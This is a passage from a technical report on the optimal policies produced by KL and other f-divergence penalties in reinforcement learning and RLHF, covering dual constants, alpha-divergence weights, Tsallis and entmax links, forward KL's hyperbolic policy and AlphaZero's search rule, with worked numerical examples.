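When β is large, every weight is close to 1, and we can expand ψ around zero. The best value of the objective is then approximately the average base reward plus Var(r)/(2β) for every smooth divergence with f''(1) = 1. The constant λ approaches the average base reward too, but the divergence affects how. For the α-family,

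λ ≈ E_π0[r] + (2 − α) Var(r)/(2β).

With β = 10, this gives 0.642 for reverse KL, and the exact value is 0.644.

When β is small, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the best option. If a single option is best and its base probability is p, its weight approaches 1/p, and λ is close to r_max − β f'(1/p). Both λ and the maximum value of the objective therefore approach r_max as β approaches zero. Under chi-squared, the policy puts all its probability on the best option before β reaches zero. In the example, it always produces C once β is 0.2 or less, and λ is then exactly 3 − 9β.

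### The optimized certainty equivalent

In the theory of risk, the minimum over λ is called the optimized certainty equivalent. There, r is an uncertain loss instead of a reward. A firm sets aside an amount λ now and later bears a cost that depends on how far the loss exceeds λ, and the optimized certainty equivalent is the lowest expected total. *Computational aspects of robust optimized certainty equivalents and option pricing* (2017) defines it, for a loss X and a cost function l, as the minimum over m of m + E[l(X − m)]. Choosing l(x) = β f*(x/β) gives the dual above. The reverse KL case is the Gibbs variational principle, by which log E_π0[exp(r)] is the largest value of E_π[r] − D_KL(π‖π0).

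*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) relies on a 2007 theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle for two properties. First, adding a constant to X raises the equivalent by that constant, which corresponds to λ absorbing a shift in rewards. Second, the equivalent is convex in X, so if learned reward models are noisy but correct on average, the average of their optimized objectives is at least as high as the best objective under the true reward, and usually higher.

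For instance, suppose that C's true reward is 1.5, and a reward model is equally likely to give it 0 or 3. Under reverse KL with β = 1, the maximum objective is 0.416 in the first case and 1.231 in the second, for an average of 0.823. Under the true reward, the maximum is 0.623. The average is higher, even though the reward errors average to zero, because the optimal policy puts more probability on C when its reward is overestimated and less when it is underestimated.

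### The penalty as an adversary

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the optimum of a penalized problem equals that of a worst-case problem with no penalty on the policy. In the worst-case problem, an adversary replaces the reward r with another reward r' to make the best attainable average reward low, but is penalized for moving r' away from r. The optimal policy for the penalized problem is also optimal for the reward the adversary chooses.

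Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a limit on what the adversary may do. Let Δ(a) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of option a. For reverse KL, the limit is

E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where their β is the inverse of the one here. For any policy, the worst average reward within this limit is exactly E_π[r] − β D_KL(π‖π0).

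The Gibbs principle gives a short proof. Applied to Δ, it states that

E_π[Δ] ≤ β D_KL(π‖π0) + β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)].

Within the limit, the logarithm is at most zero, so the adversary cannot take away more than the penalty. It can take away the full penalty by choosing Δ = β log(π/π0). This choice is within the limit because exp(Δ/β) then equals the weight π/π0, and the weights average to one.

At the optimal policy for the three responses, the worst-case Δ is −1.231 for A, −0.231 for B and 1.769 for C. The altered rewards are then the net rewards from the derivation, all equal to 1.231. Brekelmans and colleagues extend this to α-divergences, with a different limit for each. Every option the policy uses again has an altered reward equal to the best value of the objective, which is 1.02 for chi-squared. Clipped options have lower altered rewards.

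Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that this robustness is particularly relevant to learning from human preferences, where the reward is uncertain. But the limit excludes a common kind of error. By Jensen's inequality, any Δ within the limit averages at most zero under the base policy, so the adversary cannot lower C's reward without raising another reward.

Suppose C's true reward is 0 instead of 3, and the other two rewards are correct. The reverse KL policy produces C 58.7 percent of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.238, far below the objective of 1.231 and even below the base policy's 0.3. For errors outside the limit, the Gibbs inequality still gives a weaker guarantee that the average true reward is at least the objective minus β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)], which is 1.231 − 1.068 = 0.163 here.

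### A budget instead of a penalty

Instead of choosing β, a designer can fix a budget ε and maximize the average reward over all policies with D_f(π‖π0) ≤ ε. This leads to the same policies. If π is the optimal policy for some β > 0, it also solves the budget problem with ε = D_f(π‖π0). Any policy within this budget that had a higher average reward would also have a higher penalized objective than π, contradicting the optimality of π.

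The dual of the budget problem has one more unknown and one more term. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020) gives it in the form

max E_π[r] = min over β ≥ 0 and λ of λ + βε + β E_π0[f*((r − λ)/β)].

β is the multiplier on the budget, so it measures how much the best average reward rises per unit of extra divergence. For unclipped chi-squared, the earlier small-cap approximation β ≈ √(Var(r)/(2ε)) is exact, and the best average reward is E_π0[r] + √(2ε Var(r)). In the example, a budget of 0.42 gives β = 1 and an average reward of 1.44, the same as the policy found earlier. Under reverse KL, β = 1 corresponds to a budget of 0.767.

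If the budget is large enough to allow the policy that always picks the best option, it doesn't affect the solution, and β is zero. In the example, the budget must be at least the penalty given earlier for always producing C. Under forward KL that penalty is infinite, so no finite budget is enough.

Doubling every reward changes the optimal policy if the penalty weight β is fixed, but not if the divergence budget ε is fixed, because β then doubles too. Using a single β for all prompts is equivalent to setting a budget on the average divergence, and more of that budget goes to prompts whose rewards vary widely. Giving each prompt its own budget would require a separate β for each.

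### Rewards without an upper limit

An optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many options and the penalty is one of the strictly convex penalties the theorem covers. If there are infinitely many options, such as all real-valued actions or responses of any length, the rewards may have no upper limit, and the objective may be unbounded.

The dual provides a test. If the ceiling is finite for even one value of λ, the objective cannot exceed it. *Multivariate Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Measures and their Numerical Computation* (2022) uses this step to show that its risk measure is finite, by setting the amount put aside to zero. For rewards with a lower limit but no upper one, the answer depends on how fast f* grows:

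| Penalty | Growth of f*(s) for large s | Condition for a finite optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (α = 1) | exponential | E_π0[exp(r/β)] is finite |
| α above 1 | s to the power α/(α − 1) | the moment of r of order α/(α − 1) is finite under π0 |
| α below 1, including forward KL | infinite beyond s = 1/(1 − α) | the reward has an upper limit |

The chi-squared penalty requires only that the reward have finite variance. With α = 1.5, the third moment must be finite, and the order of the required moment grows without limit as α falls towards 1.

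For example, if rewards under the base policy have an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of a reward above t is exp(−t). The optimal value of the objective is then finite under chi-squared for every β > 0. Under reverse KL, it is finite only if β > 1. It equals 2 log 2 = 1.386 at β = 2 and grows without bound as β approaches 1. Under forward KL, the optimal value is infinite for every β, because a policy can keep 99 percent of the base policy and move the remaining 1 percent of the probability to options with rewards above t. This raises the average reward by roughly 0.01t, while the forward KL penalty is at most −β log 0.99, about 0.01β, however large t is.

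The optimal value can be finite even when no policy attains it. Under forward KL, this can happen even with bounded rewards, if there are infinitely many options and the extra probability has to concentrate at the supremum of the rewards.

### Estimating λ and sampling from the optimal policy

A language model has too many possible responses to average over them all. But drawing responses from the base policy and scoring them is easy, and is enough to estimate λ and to sample from the optimal policy without further training.

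Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this for the chi-squared penalty. For each prompt, their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy, score them, and find the λ for which their weights average to one.
2. Draw new responses from the base policy, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, where M is the largest weight that any response could have.
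3. Return the first accepted response. If all N new responses fail, return one more draw from the base policy.

Their λ equals the λ here minus β, since they write the weight as (r − λ)/β instead of 1 + (r − λ)/β.

The second step is standard rejection sampling. On each try, response a is drawn and accepted with probability π0(a)u(a)/M. This is proportional to π(a), so accepted responses follow the optimal policy.

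In the example with β = 1, the weights of A, B and C are 0.4, 1.4 and 3.4, so M = 3.4. The procedure accepts A 12 percent of the time, B 41 percent of the time and C always. An acceptance takes 3.4 draws on average, and the chance that twenty draws in a row fail is about one in a thousand.

The number of draws needed depends on M. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then λ is at least 0, and under chi-squared M is at most 1 + R_max/β. Huang and colleagues accordingly find that about R_max/β draws, up to logarithmic factors, are enough both to estimate λ and to sample. Under reverse KL, the largest weight can grow exponentially in R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, chi-squared weights cannot exceed 11. A reverse KL weight can come close to exp(10), about 22,000, if high rewards are very rare under the base policy, and rejection sampling would then need about that many draws per response.

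An error in the estimate of λ has a limited effect. Under reverse KL, the error multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in rejection sampling as long as M is still large enough. Under chi-squared, accepted responses follow the optimal policy for a slightly different β, equal to the original β times the true average of the misestimated weights. For example, ten draws miss response C about 35 percent of the time, and if the estimate of λ is then 0.33 instead of 0.6, the procedure samples from the optimal policy for β = 1.27.

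Huang and colleagues compare their procedure with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. In best-of-N sampling, N controls both the amount of computation and how hard the method exploits the reward model, and they prove that the loss from reward errors can grow with N. In their procedure, β controls the exploitation. A larger N only brings the output closer to the optimal policy for that β, so their guarantee on the true reward does not weaken.

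## Why does reverse KL give exponential weights, and which family is it the limit of?

The scaled generator of reverse KL, u log u − u + 1, has slope log u, and the inverse of the logarithm is the exponential. Each option's weight is therefore exp((r(a) − λ)/β). Splitting the exponent gives

π(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z = exp(λ/β) = E_π0[exp(r/β)].

Latham and Moharrami call this a Gibbs policy. When the base policy is uniform, the Gibbs policy reduces to the softmax function, which neural networks commonly use to turn scores into probabilities.

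For the three responses with β = 1, the calculation is short:

| Response | Base probability | exp(r) | Product | Divided by Z = 3.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.1 | 20.086 | 2.009 | 0.587 |

The weights are 0.29, 0.79 and 5.87. An option gains probability only if its reward is above λ = log 3.424 = 1.231, so B loses probability even though its reward of 1 is above the average base reward of 0.6.

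*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) derives the same policy from the unscaled generator u log u, which changes λ but not Z.

### Why λ becomes a divisor only here

We saw earlier that dividing by Z is correct for all rewards only if the weight function is exponential. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that shifting every reward by the same amount always multiplies all the weights by a common factor, so that ψ(s + c) = k(c)ψ(s) for every s and c. Under the scaling f'(1) = 0 we have ψ(0) = 1, so setting s = 0 gives k(c) = ψ(c), and therefore

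ψ(s + c) = ψ(s)ψ(c).

Then log ψ(s + t) = log ψ(s) + log ψ(t), and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin. So ψ(s) = exp(ks) for some constant k, and the scaling f''(1) = 1 gives k = 1. The corresponding slope is f'(u) = log u, which is the slope for reverse KL.

The same property has two other consequences. First, the relative odds of two options depend only on those two options:

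π(a)/π(b) = (π0(a)/π0(b)) exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

In the example, C is 3.35 times as likely as A under reverse KL, and raising B's reward from 1 to 2 does not change that ratio. Under chi-squared, the same change raises the ratio from 1.4 to 5.2 because it changes λ.

Second, if each optimized policy becomes the base policy for the next round, the exponentials multiply and their exponents add, so two rounds with β = 2 and the same rewards give exactly the same policy as one round with β = 1. This doesn't hold for chi-squared, where two rounds with β = 2 give probabilities of 0.206, 0.356 and 0.438, but one round with β = 1 gives 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34.

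### The α-family

Belousov and Peters arrive at the α-divergences by replacing the logarithm in the slope of reverse KL with a power function that behaves like it near u = 1:

f'(u) = (u^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1).

To find the weights, set this equal to s = (r − λ)/β and solve for u. Multiplying by α − 1 and adding 1 gives u^(α−1) = 1 + (α − 1)s, so

u = [1 + (α − 1)(r − λ)/β]_+^(1/(α−1)).

The subscript + means that a negative bracket counts as zero. This matters only for α above 1, because for α below 1 the lower bound on λ found earlier keeps every bracket positive.

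The formula is undefined at α = 1, but the limit exists. Taking logarithms,

log u = log(1 + (α − 1)s)/(α − 1) = s − (α − 1)s²/2 + …

As α approaches 1, every term after the first vanishes, leaving u = exp(s). Continuously compounded interest has the same limit. With n = 1/(α − 1), the weight is (1 + s/n)^n, which is the growth from interest at a total rate of s compounded in n instalments. For s = 3, the weight is 4 at α = 2, 6.25 at α = 1.5, 13.8 at α = 1.1 and 19.2 at α = 1.01, compared with exp(3) = 20.1. For α below 1, the weight approaches exp(3) from above, with 35.4 at α = 0.9 and 21.0 at α = 0.99.

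The normalizing constant λ converges too. At each fixed λ, the average weight approaches its value under reverse KL. Since the average falls as λ rises, the λ at which it equals 1 also converges. With α = 1.1, the three responses have probabilities of 0.181, 0.263 and 0.556, fairly close to those under the exponential policy.

Besides α = 1 and α = 2, there is at least one more value for which λ needs no numerical search. At α = 1.5 the weights are squares, so the normalization equation is quadratic in λ. If no weight is clipped, its solution is

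λ = E_π0[r] + 2β(1 − √(1 − Var(r)/(4β²))).

For the example this gives 0.822, the value found earlier by numerical search.

### Three kinds of growth

The weight function is the inverse of f', so its slope where the weight equals u is 1/f''(u), which for the α-family is u^(2−α). At α = 2, the weight therefore grows at a constant rate as the reward rises. At α = 1, it grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the growth is exponential. At α = 0, the rate is proportional to the square of its size, so the weight becomes infinite at a finite reward.

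For α above 1, options with rewards at or below λ − β/(α − 1) get zero probability. Above this cutoff, the weight grows as a power of the reward's excess over it, with exponent 2 at α = 1.5, 1 at α = 2 and 1/2 at α = 3. If the best option has base probability p, it gets all the probability once its reward exceeds the second-best reward by at least βp^(1−α)/(α − 1).

For α below 1, no option's weight reaches zero, but the weight grows without bound as the reward approaches λ + β/(1 − α). As α approaches 1, the clipping point (from above) or the point of divergence (from below) moves off to infinity, so the exponential limit has neither.

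The table gives the weight as a function of s = (r − λ)/β, with two sample values.

| α | Penalty | Weight | Limit on s | Weight at s = −1 | Weight at s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | – | (1 − 10s)^(−1/10) | below 0.1 | 0.79 | impossible |
| −1 | Neyman chi-squared | 1/√(1 − 2s) | below 0.5 | 0.58 | impossible |
| 0 | Forward KL | 1/(1 − s) | below 1 | 0.50 | impossible |
| 1/2 | Squared Hellinger | 1/(1 − s/2)² | below 2 | 0.44 | 16 |
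| 1 | Reverse KL | exp(s) | none | 0.37 | 4.48 |
| 2 | Chi-squared | 1 + s | clipped at −1 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 3 | – | √(1 + 2s) | clipped at −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 11 | – | (1 + 10s)^(1/10) | clipped at −0.1 | 0 | 1.32 |

The rows pair off around α = 1. Where both sides are defined, the weight for α at s is one divided by the weight for 2 − α at −s. For example, chi-squared pairs with forward KL. Belousov and Peters note that the divergences themselves pair off around 1/2, because swapping π and π0 turns α into 1 − α. They were surprised that the effect of α on learning was not symmetric around 1/2. The weights suggest that this is because swapping the arguments of a divergence does not mirror its optimal policy.

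Any of these policies that gives every option positive probability can also be obtained with reverse KL and a transformed reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) derives the transformed reward, which is β log ψ((r − λ)/β) plus a constant. For α above 1, the transformation compresses differences among high rewards and stretches them among low ones. In the example, the chi-squared policy with β = 1 is the one reverse KL would give if the reward gap between A and B were 1.25 instead of 1 and the gap between B and C were 0.89 instead of 2. The transformation depends on λ, and therefore on all the rewards for the prompt, so we can't transform one response's reward without knowing the others.

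### The extremes

Belousov and Peters relate very negative α to ε-greedy action selection, which picks the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among the rest. Very large α gives a rule they call ε-elimination, which drops the worst actions and treats the others about equally.

Both patterns appear with ten equally likely options whose rewards are the integers from 0 to 9, with β = 1. At α = −9, the best option gets 37.8 percent, and each of the others gets between 6.4 and 7.9 percent. At α = 11, the two worst options get nothing, the third-worst gets 0.3 percent, and each of the remaining seven gets between 12.6 and 15.3 percent. Reverse KL gives the best option 63.2 percent, the next 23.3 percent and the worst less than 0.01 percent.

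The patterns hold for large but finite α. As α goes to plus or minus infinity, the policy from a single update at fixed β returns to the base policy. At α = −99, the best of the ten options gets only 15.3 percent, and at α = 101 even the worst option still has 4.4 percent. With a very negative α, the penalty effectively prevents any option's weight from falling much below 1, and with a very large α, it prevents any weight from rising much above 1. Because probabilities sum to one, either restriction is enough to keep the whole policy near the base policy. Belousov and Peters list a purely greedy policy as the limit at minus infinity for every β, which is wrong for a single update at fixed β, although repeated updates, each starting from the last policy, can still end up greedy.

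### Three numberings of α

Papers define α differently. This report uses Belousov and Peters' convention. Wang and colleagues' α is 1 minus the α used here. A third convention, associated with the statistician Shun-ichi Amari, puts the two KL divergences at −1 and 1, so the α used here is half the sum of Amari's α and 1.

| Penalty | α here | α in Wang and colleagues' numbering | Amari's α |
|---|---|---|---|
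| Neyman chi-squared | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues use their formula only for α between 0 and 1, so the other entries in that column extend it beyond that range. The convention varies even among recent language-model papers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) has reverse KL at α = 1, and *APO* (2025) has it at α = 0, so a result for "α = 0.9" could describe a penalty close to either forward or reverse KL.

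Zhang and Ba use Amari's numbering and a generator whose slope at u = 1 is not zero. Their formula for the weights lacks the leading 1 inside the bracket, and their λ is higher by β/(1 − α), using this report's numbering for α. The policy is the same, but the difference in λ grows without bound as α approaches 1, so the exponential limit is hard to see in their version.

### Tsallis statistics and entmax

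The α-weights have a longer history in physics. In 1988 Constantino Tsallis proposed a generalization of standard statistical mechanics that replaces the exponential with the q-exponential,

exp_q(x) = [1 + (1 − q)x]_+^(1/(1−q)).

Setting q = 2 − α gives the weight function above, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) makes this substitution explicitly. Reinforcement learning papers, such as *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022), often use the index 2 − q instead, which equals α. According to *Sparse and Continuous Attention Mechanisms* (2020), earlier work on these distributions focused on heavy tails, which correspond to α below 1. That paper studies α above 1, where some options get exactly zero probability.

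Machine learning researchers met the same functions while looking for alternatives to softmax. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) introduced entmax, which chooses the probabilities p that maximize Σ p(a)z(a) plus a Tsallis entropy, where z(a) is the score of option a. The solution is

p(a) = [(α − 1)z(a) − τ]_+^(1/(α−1)),

with τ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. It becomes softmax as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it is a function called sparsemax. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) samples each next word from an entmax distribution, so that some words are impossible rather than merely unlikely. In reinforcement learning, *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) rewards a policy for its Tsallis entropy with α = 2 and finds that the optimal policy is a sparsemax distribution.

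Entmax is the α-divergence policy with a uniform base policy, but with the rewards scaled differently. With n options, the policy for rewards r and penalty strength β is entmax applied to the scores r/(βn^(α−1)). To keep the scores fixed as α rises, β has to shrink by a factor of n for each unit of α. *Sparse Text Generation* can therefore say that entmax picks only the highest-scoring option as α goes to infinity, even though the policy at fixed β goes back to uniform.

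*General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) allows a non-uniform base. Its Tsallis KL divergence with index q is q times the α-divergence with α = q, so at the same penalty strength it restrains small policy steps q times as much.

Zhu and colleagues also consider repeated updates. Under reverse KL, the policy after k rounds depends only on the sum of the k reward estimates. At α = 2, two rounds multiply the base probabilities by (1 + x)(1 + y) = 1 + x + y + xy, where x and y are the two shifted rewards. The xy term favors actions that do well in both rounds. They write the product without the normalizing constants, repeating the misplaced-normalizer problem, so x and y have to include the shift by λ. They concede that they have no concrete evidence of how the extra terms help.

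### Early experiments

Belousov and Peters tested the family on small problems. In all of them, β was the same for every α at a given update.

The first was a ten-armed bandit, with arm values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a uniform starting policy, and β held at 2. With large positive α, the policy dropped bad arms one at a time. Large negative α moved probability to the best arm and left the others about equal. When α was 1 or more, the policy could take a long time at the end to settle on one of the two best arms. It settled faster when α was below 1.

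The second bandit had twenty arms with noisy rewards (variance 0.5), so the agent had to estimate each arm's value. It updated its policy every 20 steps, and β started at 1 and fell by 20 percent after each update. Belousov and Peters averaged 400 runs and measured regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Regret was highest at extreme values of α. With very negative values, the agent often settled on a suboptimal arm too early, and with very positive ones it sometimes eliminated the best arm. Values from 0 to 2 did about as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, after around 400 steps. Slightly negative values had the lowest regret over short runs, and values between 0 and 2 had the lowest over longer ones.

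They then tested three small environments with several states: an eight-state Chain, CliffWalking and FrozenLake. They ran each setting ten times, for 30 to 50 policy updates with 800 to 2,000 samples per update. Policies with negative α improved fastest at first, but those with α between 0 and 1 overtook them. Learning was erratic with α above 1, and runs with α = 10 sometimes never reached the best policy. Learning was most stable and reliable with α between 0 and 1, and on FrozenLake α = 1/2 did better than either KL divergence.

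The problems with α above 1 came from clipping, which sets an action's probability to zero. If an unlucky estimate made a good action look bad, the update could clip it, and because the updated policy became the next base policy, no later update could bring the action back. In RLHF with a fixed base policy, a clipped response can return when the reward estimate improves, so this evidence against α above 1 applies only partly there. The experiments were also small, and all values of α shared one schedule for β, so some might have done better with their own.

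Later work on a larger benchmark suggests that q = 2 often works better than q = 1. Zhu and colleagues modified Munchausen Value Iteration, which imposes a KL penalty indirectly by adding a multiple of the chosen action's log-probability to the reward. They compared the standard version, q = 1, with q = 2 on Atari video games, using three runs per game. The q = 2 version was much better in about five games, roughly doubled the score in another five, was comparable in seven and was slightly worse in three. They also found that values of q between 0 and 1, the range Belousov and Peters favored, tended to perform poorly.

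The comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence. When q is not 1, the algorithm only approximates the Tsallis KL penalty, because it drops a term that is small at q = 2 and grows with q. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the new version on two of the games but used published settings for the standard version.

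## What policy does a forward KL penalty give?

We saw that an option's weight under forward KL is 1/(1 − s), with s = (r(a) − λ)/β. The optimal policy is therefore

π(a) = β π0(a)/(c − r(a)), where c = λ + β.

The weight β/(c − r(a)) is a hyperbola in the reward, so we can call this the hyperbolic policy. The earlier lower bound on λ keeps c above the highest reward.

For the three responses with β = 1, bisection gave λ = 2.149, so c = 3.149.

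| Response | c − r | Weight | Probability | Probability under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.149 | 0.32 | 0.191 | 0.175 |
| B | 2.149 | 0.47 | 0.140 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.149 | 6.70 | 0.670 | 0.587 |

Forward KL gives more probability than reverse KL does to the best and worst responses, and less to the one in between.

### Bounds on the constant

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, prove that c lies between two values that are easy to compute:

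max over a of [r(a) + β π0(a)] ≤ c ≤ r_max + β.

The lower bound holds because the probability β π0(a)/(c − r(a)) is at most one, which gives c ≥ r(a) + β π0(a). The upper bound holds because λ ≤ r_max, as we saw earlier.

In the example, the bounds are 3.1 and 4. The lower bound is a safe starting point for Newton's method, which went wrong earlier when it started too high. The sum of the probabilities is a convex, decreasing function of c, so each Newton step from the left of the solution stops short of it. Starting at 3.1, the method gives 3.133, 3.148 and 3.149.

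The lower bound has a more surprising consequence. Under forward KL, λ is the average reward of the optimal policy, so that average is c − β. If the best option has base probability p, then

E_π[r] ≥ r_max − β(1 − p).

The optimal policy's expected reward is therefore within β of the highest reward, however unlikely the best response was under the base policy. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the better one has a base probability of one in a million, and β = 0.1. The hyperbolic policy produces the better response 90 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent under reverse KL. If the reward of 1 is a reward-model error, the forward KL penalty has led to a policy that puts 90 percent of its probability on a bad response that the base model almost never gave.

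### Why low rewards keep a share and high rewards can take so much

Let g be the gap between the highest reward and the reward of option a. Since c is between r_max and r_max + β,

β π0(a)/(g + β) ≤ π(a) ≤ β π0(a)/g.

Every option keeps a nonzero probability, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/g when the gap g is large. If we raise C's reward from 3 to 10, A still gets 5.9 percent of the probability under forward KL, but only 0.03 percent under reverse KL.

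Forward KL is Σ π0(a) log(π0(a)/π(a)), an average over the base policy's choices. This average is large if the new policy rarely produces an option with substantial base probability, and infinite if it never does. Concentrating probability on one option adds little penalty in itself, because the marginal penalty always stays below β.

For example, a policy might follow the base policy half the time and otherwise give one particular response whose base probability is one in a million. No weight falls below one half, so forward KL is at most log 2, or about 0.69. Reverse KL is about 6.2, and it grows as the response gets rarer.

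Researchers often call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, and argue that forward KL promotes diverse outputs, while reverse KL may give zero probability to some responses that the base policy can produce. In the unrestricted problem, however, the exponential policy, which is optimal under reverse KL, also gives all of those responses positive probability. The forward KL policy isn't necessarily more varied, either. In the example at β = 1, its entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0.86, against 0.96 under reverse KL. Forward KL guarantees each response only a small share of the probability, so one response can still have most of it.

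### When part of the probability must sit at the top

With infinitely many options, there may be no c for which the hyperbolic weights average to one. Suppose that rewards under the base policy are spread over [0, 1] with density 2(1 − r), so high rewards are rare and no single option has positive probability. The hyperbolic policy would have a total probability of

∫ 2(1 − r) β/(c − r) dr, taken from 0 to 1.

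This total is largest at the smallest allowed value, c = 1, where the factors 1 − r cancel and leave 2β. With β = 0.25, the hyperbolic part can therefore hold at most half the probability.

If we allow the policy to use an option with a reward of exactly 1 and zero base probability, the optimal policy puts half its probability on that option and spreads the other half evenly over rewards from 0 to 1. Its average reward is 0.75, which is β below the maximum, and its objective is 0.528. If we allow only options the base policy can produce, no policy attains 0.528, but policies can come as close as we like by putting half their probability in an ever narrower band of rewards just below 1 and spreading the rest as before.

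Probability gathers at the maximum reward when β E_π0[1/(r_max − r)] is below one. In this example, the average of 1/(r_max − r) under π0 is 2, so this happens for β below 0.5. If rewards are instead uniform on [0, 1] under π0, the average is infinite, so some c normalizes the policy for every β. With β = 0.25, c is 1.019 and the policy puts 46 percent of its probability on rewards above 0.9.

With finitely many options a solution always exists, but much of the probability can still gather on the best one. For example, consider 10,000 options that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards at evenly spaced quantiles of the density 2(1 − r), and again let β = 0.25. The best option gets about 48 percent of the probability, more than 4,800 times its reference probability. The second-best gets 0.5 percent, although its reward is only 0.005 lower. A language model has far more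 possible responses, so the optimum could depend heavily on which response the reward model happens to rank first.

### Jensen–Shannon and a mixture of the two KLs

The same gathering can happen under any penalty whose slope has a finite limit at infinity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another example. Its common unscaled generator has slope log(2u/(1 + u)). Setting this equal to s = (r − λ)/β gives e^s = 2u/(1 + u), and solving for u gives

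u = e^s/(2 − e^s), for s below log 2.

With the scaled generator, s/2 replaces s. In the unscaled form, we can also write the weight as 1/(exp((c − r)/β) − 1), where c is now λ + β log 2. This is the Bose–Einstein formula from physics. When r is far below c, the weight falls exponentially as r decreases, as it does under reverse KL. When r is near c, the weight is approximately β/(c − r), as it is under forward KL.

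With the scaled generator and β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.146, 0.143 and 0.711. The worst response gets less probability than under either KL penalty, and the best gets more. For the density 2(1 − r) and β = 0.25, 39 percent of the probability is on the highest reward, compared with 50 percent under forward KL.

Adding reverse KL to forward KL prevents this gathering of probability. The sum has generator u log u − log u, and its slope, log u + 1 − 1/u, has no upper limit. The 1/u term dominates for small weights, so the probability of a poor option shrinks roughly as one over the reward gap. The logarithm dominates for large weights, so the weights of the best options grow exponentially with reward. After scaling, this penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.190, 0.172 and 0.638.

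Wu and colleagues tested the unscaled sum in a simulation with ten actions, where a learner had to infer rewards from comparisons. The learner's shortfall from the optimum was smaller than under reverse KL. But the unscaled sum has curvature 2 at the base policy, so it penalizes small steps twice as strongly as reverse KL does. Wu and colleagues also measured each shortfall against a different penalized objective. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the penalty's shape.

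### AlphaZero's search rule

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, chooses moves by simulating possible continuations. It has a neural network that gives each action a prior probability, which plays the part of π0. At each position in a simulation, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + k π0(a) √N/(1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the current estimate of the action's value, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and k is a constant. AlphaZero's designers arrived at this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues show that it approximately solves a forward KL problem.

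With m actions, define the search's visit shares as π̂(a) = (1 + n(a))/(m + N), which counts one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. If we set β = k√N/(m + N), the rule picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + β π0(a)/π̂(a).

Rearranging the formula for the hyperbolic policy π, with Q as the reward, gives Q(a) + β π0(a)/π(a) = c for every action. The score that AlphaZero maximizes is therefore c + β π0(a)(1/π̂(a) − 1/π(a)). The visit shares π̂ and the optimal probabilities π both sum to one, so at least one action has a visit share no higher than its optimal probability, and that action's score is at least c. The highest score is then also at least c, so the search never visits an action whose visit share already exceeds its optimal probability.

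We can check this on the running example by setting Q to 0, 1 and 3 and holding β at 1. After 17 visits, the shares are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65, close to the exact 0.191, 0.140 and 0.670.

If the target stays fixed, no share differs from its optimal value by more than (m − 1)/(m + N). In a real search the target moves, because the value estimates change and β falls roughly as 1/√N. The bound still suggests why short searches might do badly, since with 18 actions it allows an error of 0.74 after five simulations, compared with 0.25 after 50.

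For a general f, the corresponding search rule picks the action with the highest Q(a) − β f'(π̂(a)/π0(a)). The squared Hellinger penalty gives a version of UCT, an older search rule, with prior probabilities added.

Grill and colleagues then replaced the visit shares with the exact hyperbolic policy in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. They computed the policy by bisection between the bounds above, and used it to choose actions in the environment, to choose actions during the search, and as the network's training target. They tuned the settings for the original MuZero and kept them for the modified version.

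On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with eight runs per setting, the exact version did much better with five simulations per move and slightly better with 50. The two performed comparably from around 24 simulations. With five simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target. With 50, the gain came mostly from using the exact policy inside the search, perhaps because positions deep in the search tree still get few visits.

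They also compared the versions on four simulated robot-control tasks, using camera images as input. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Task | MuZero | Exact hyperbolic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 925 | 941 |
| Walker, stand | 959 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 533 | 644 |
| Cheetah, run | 887 | 882 |

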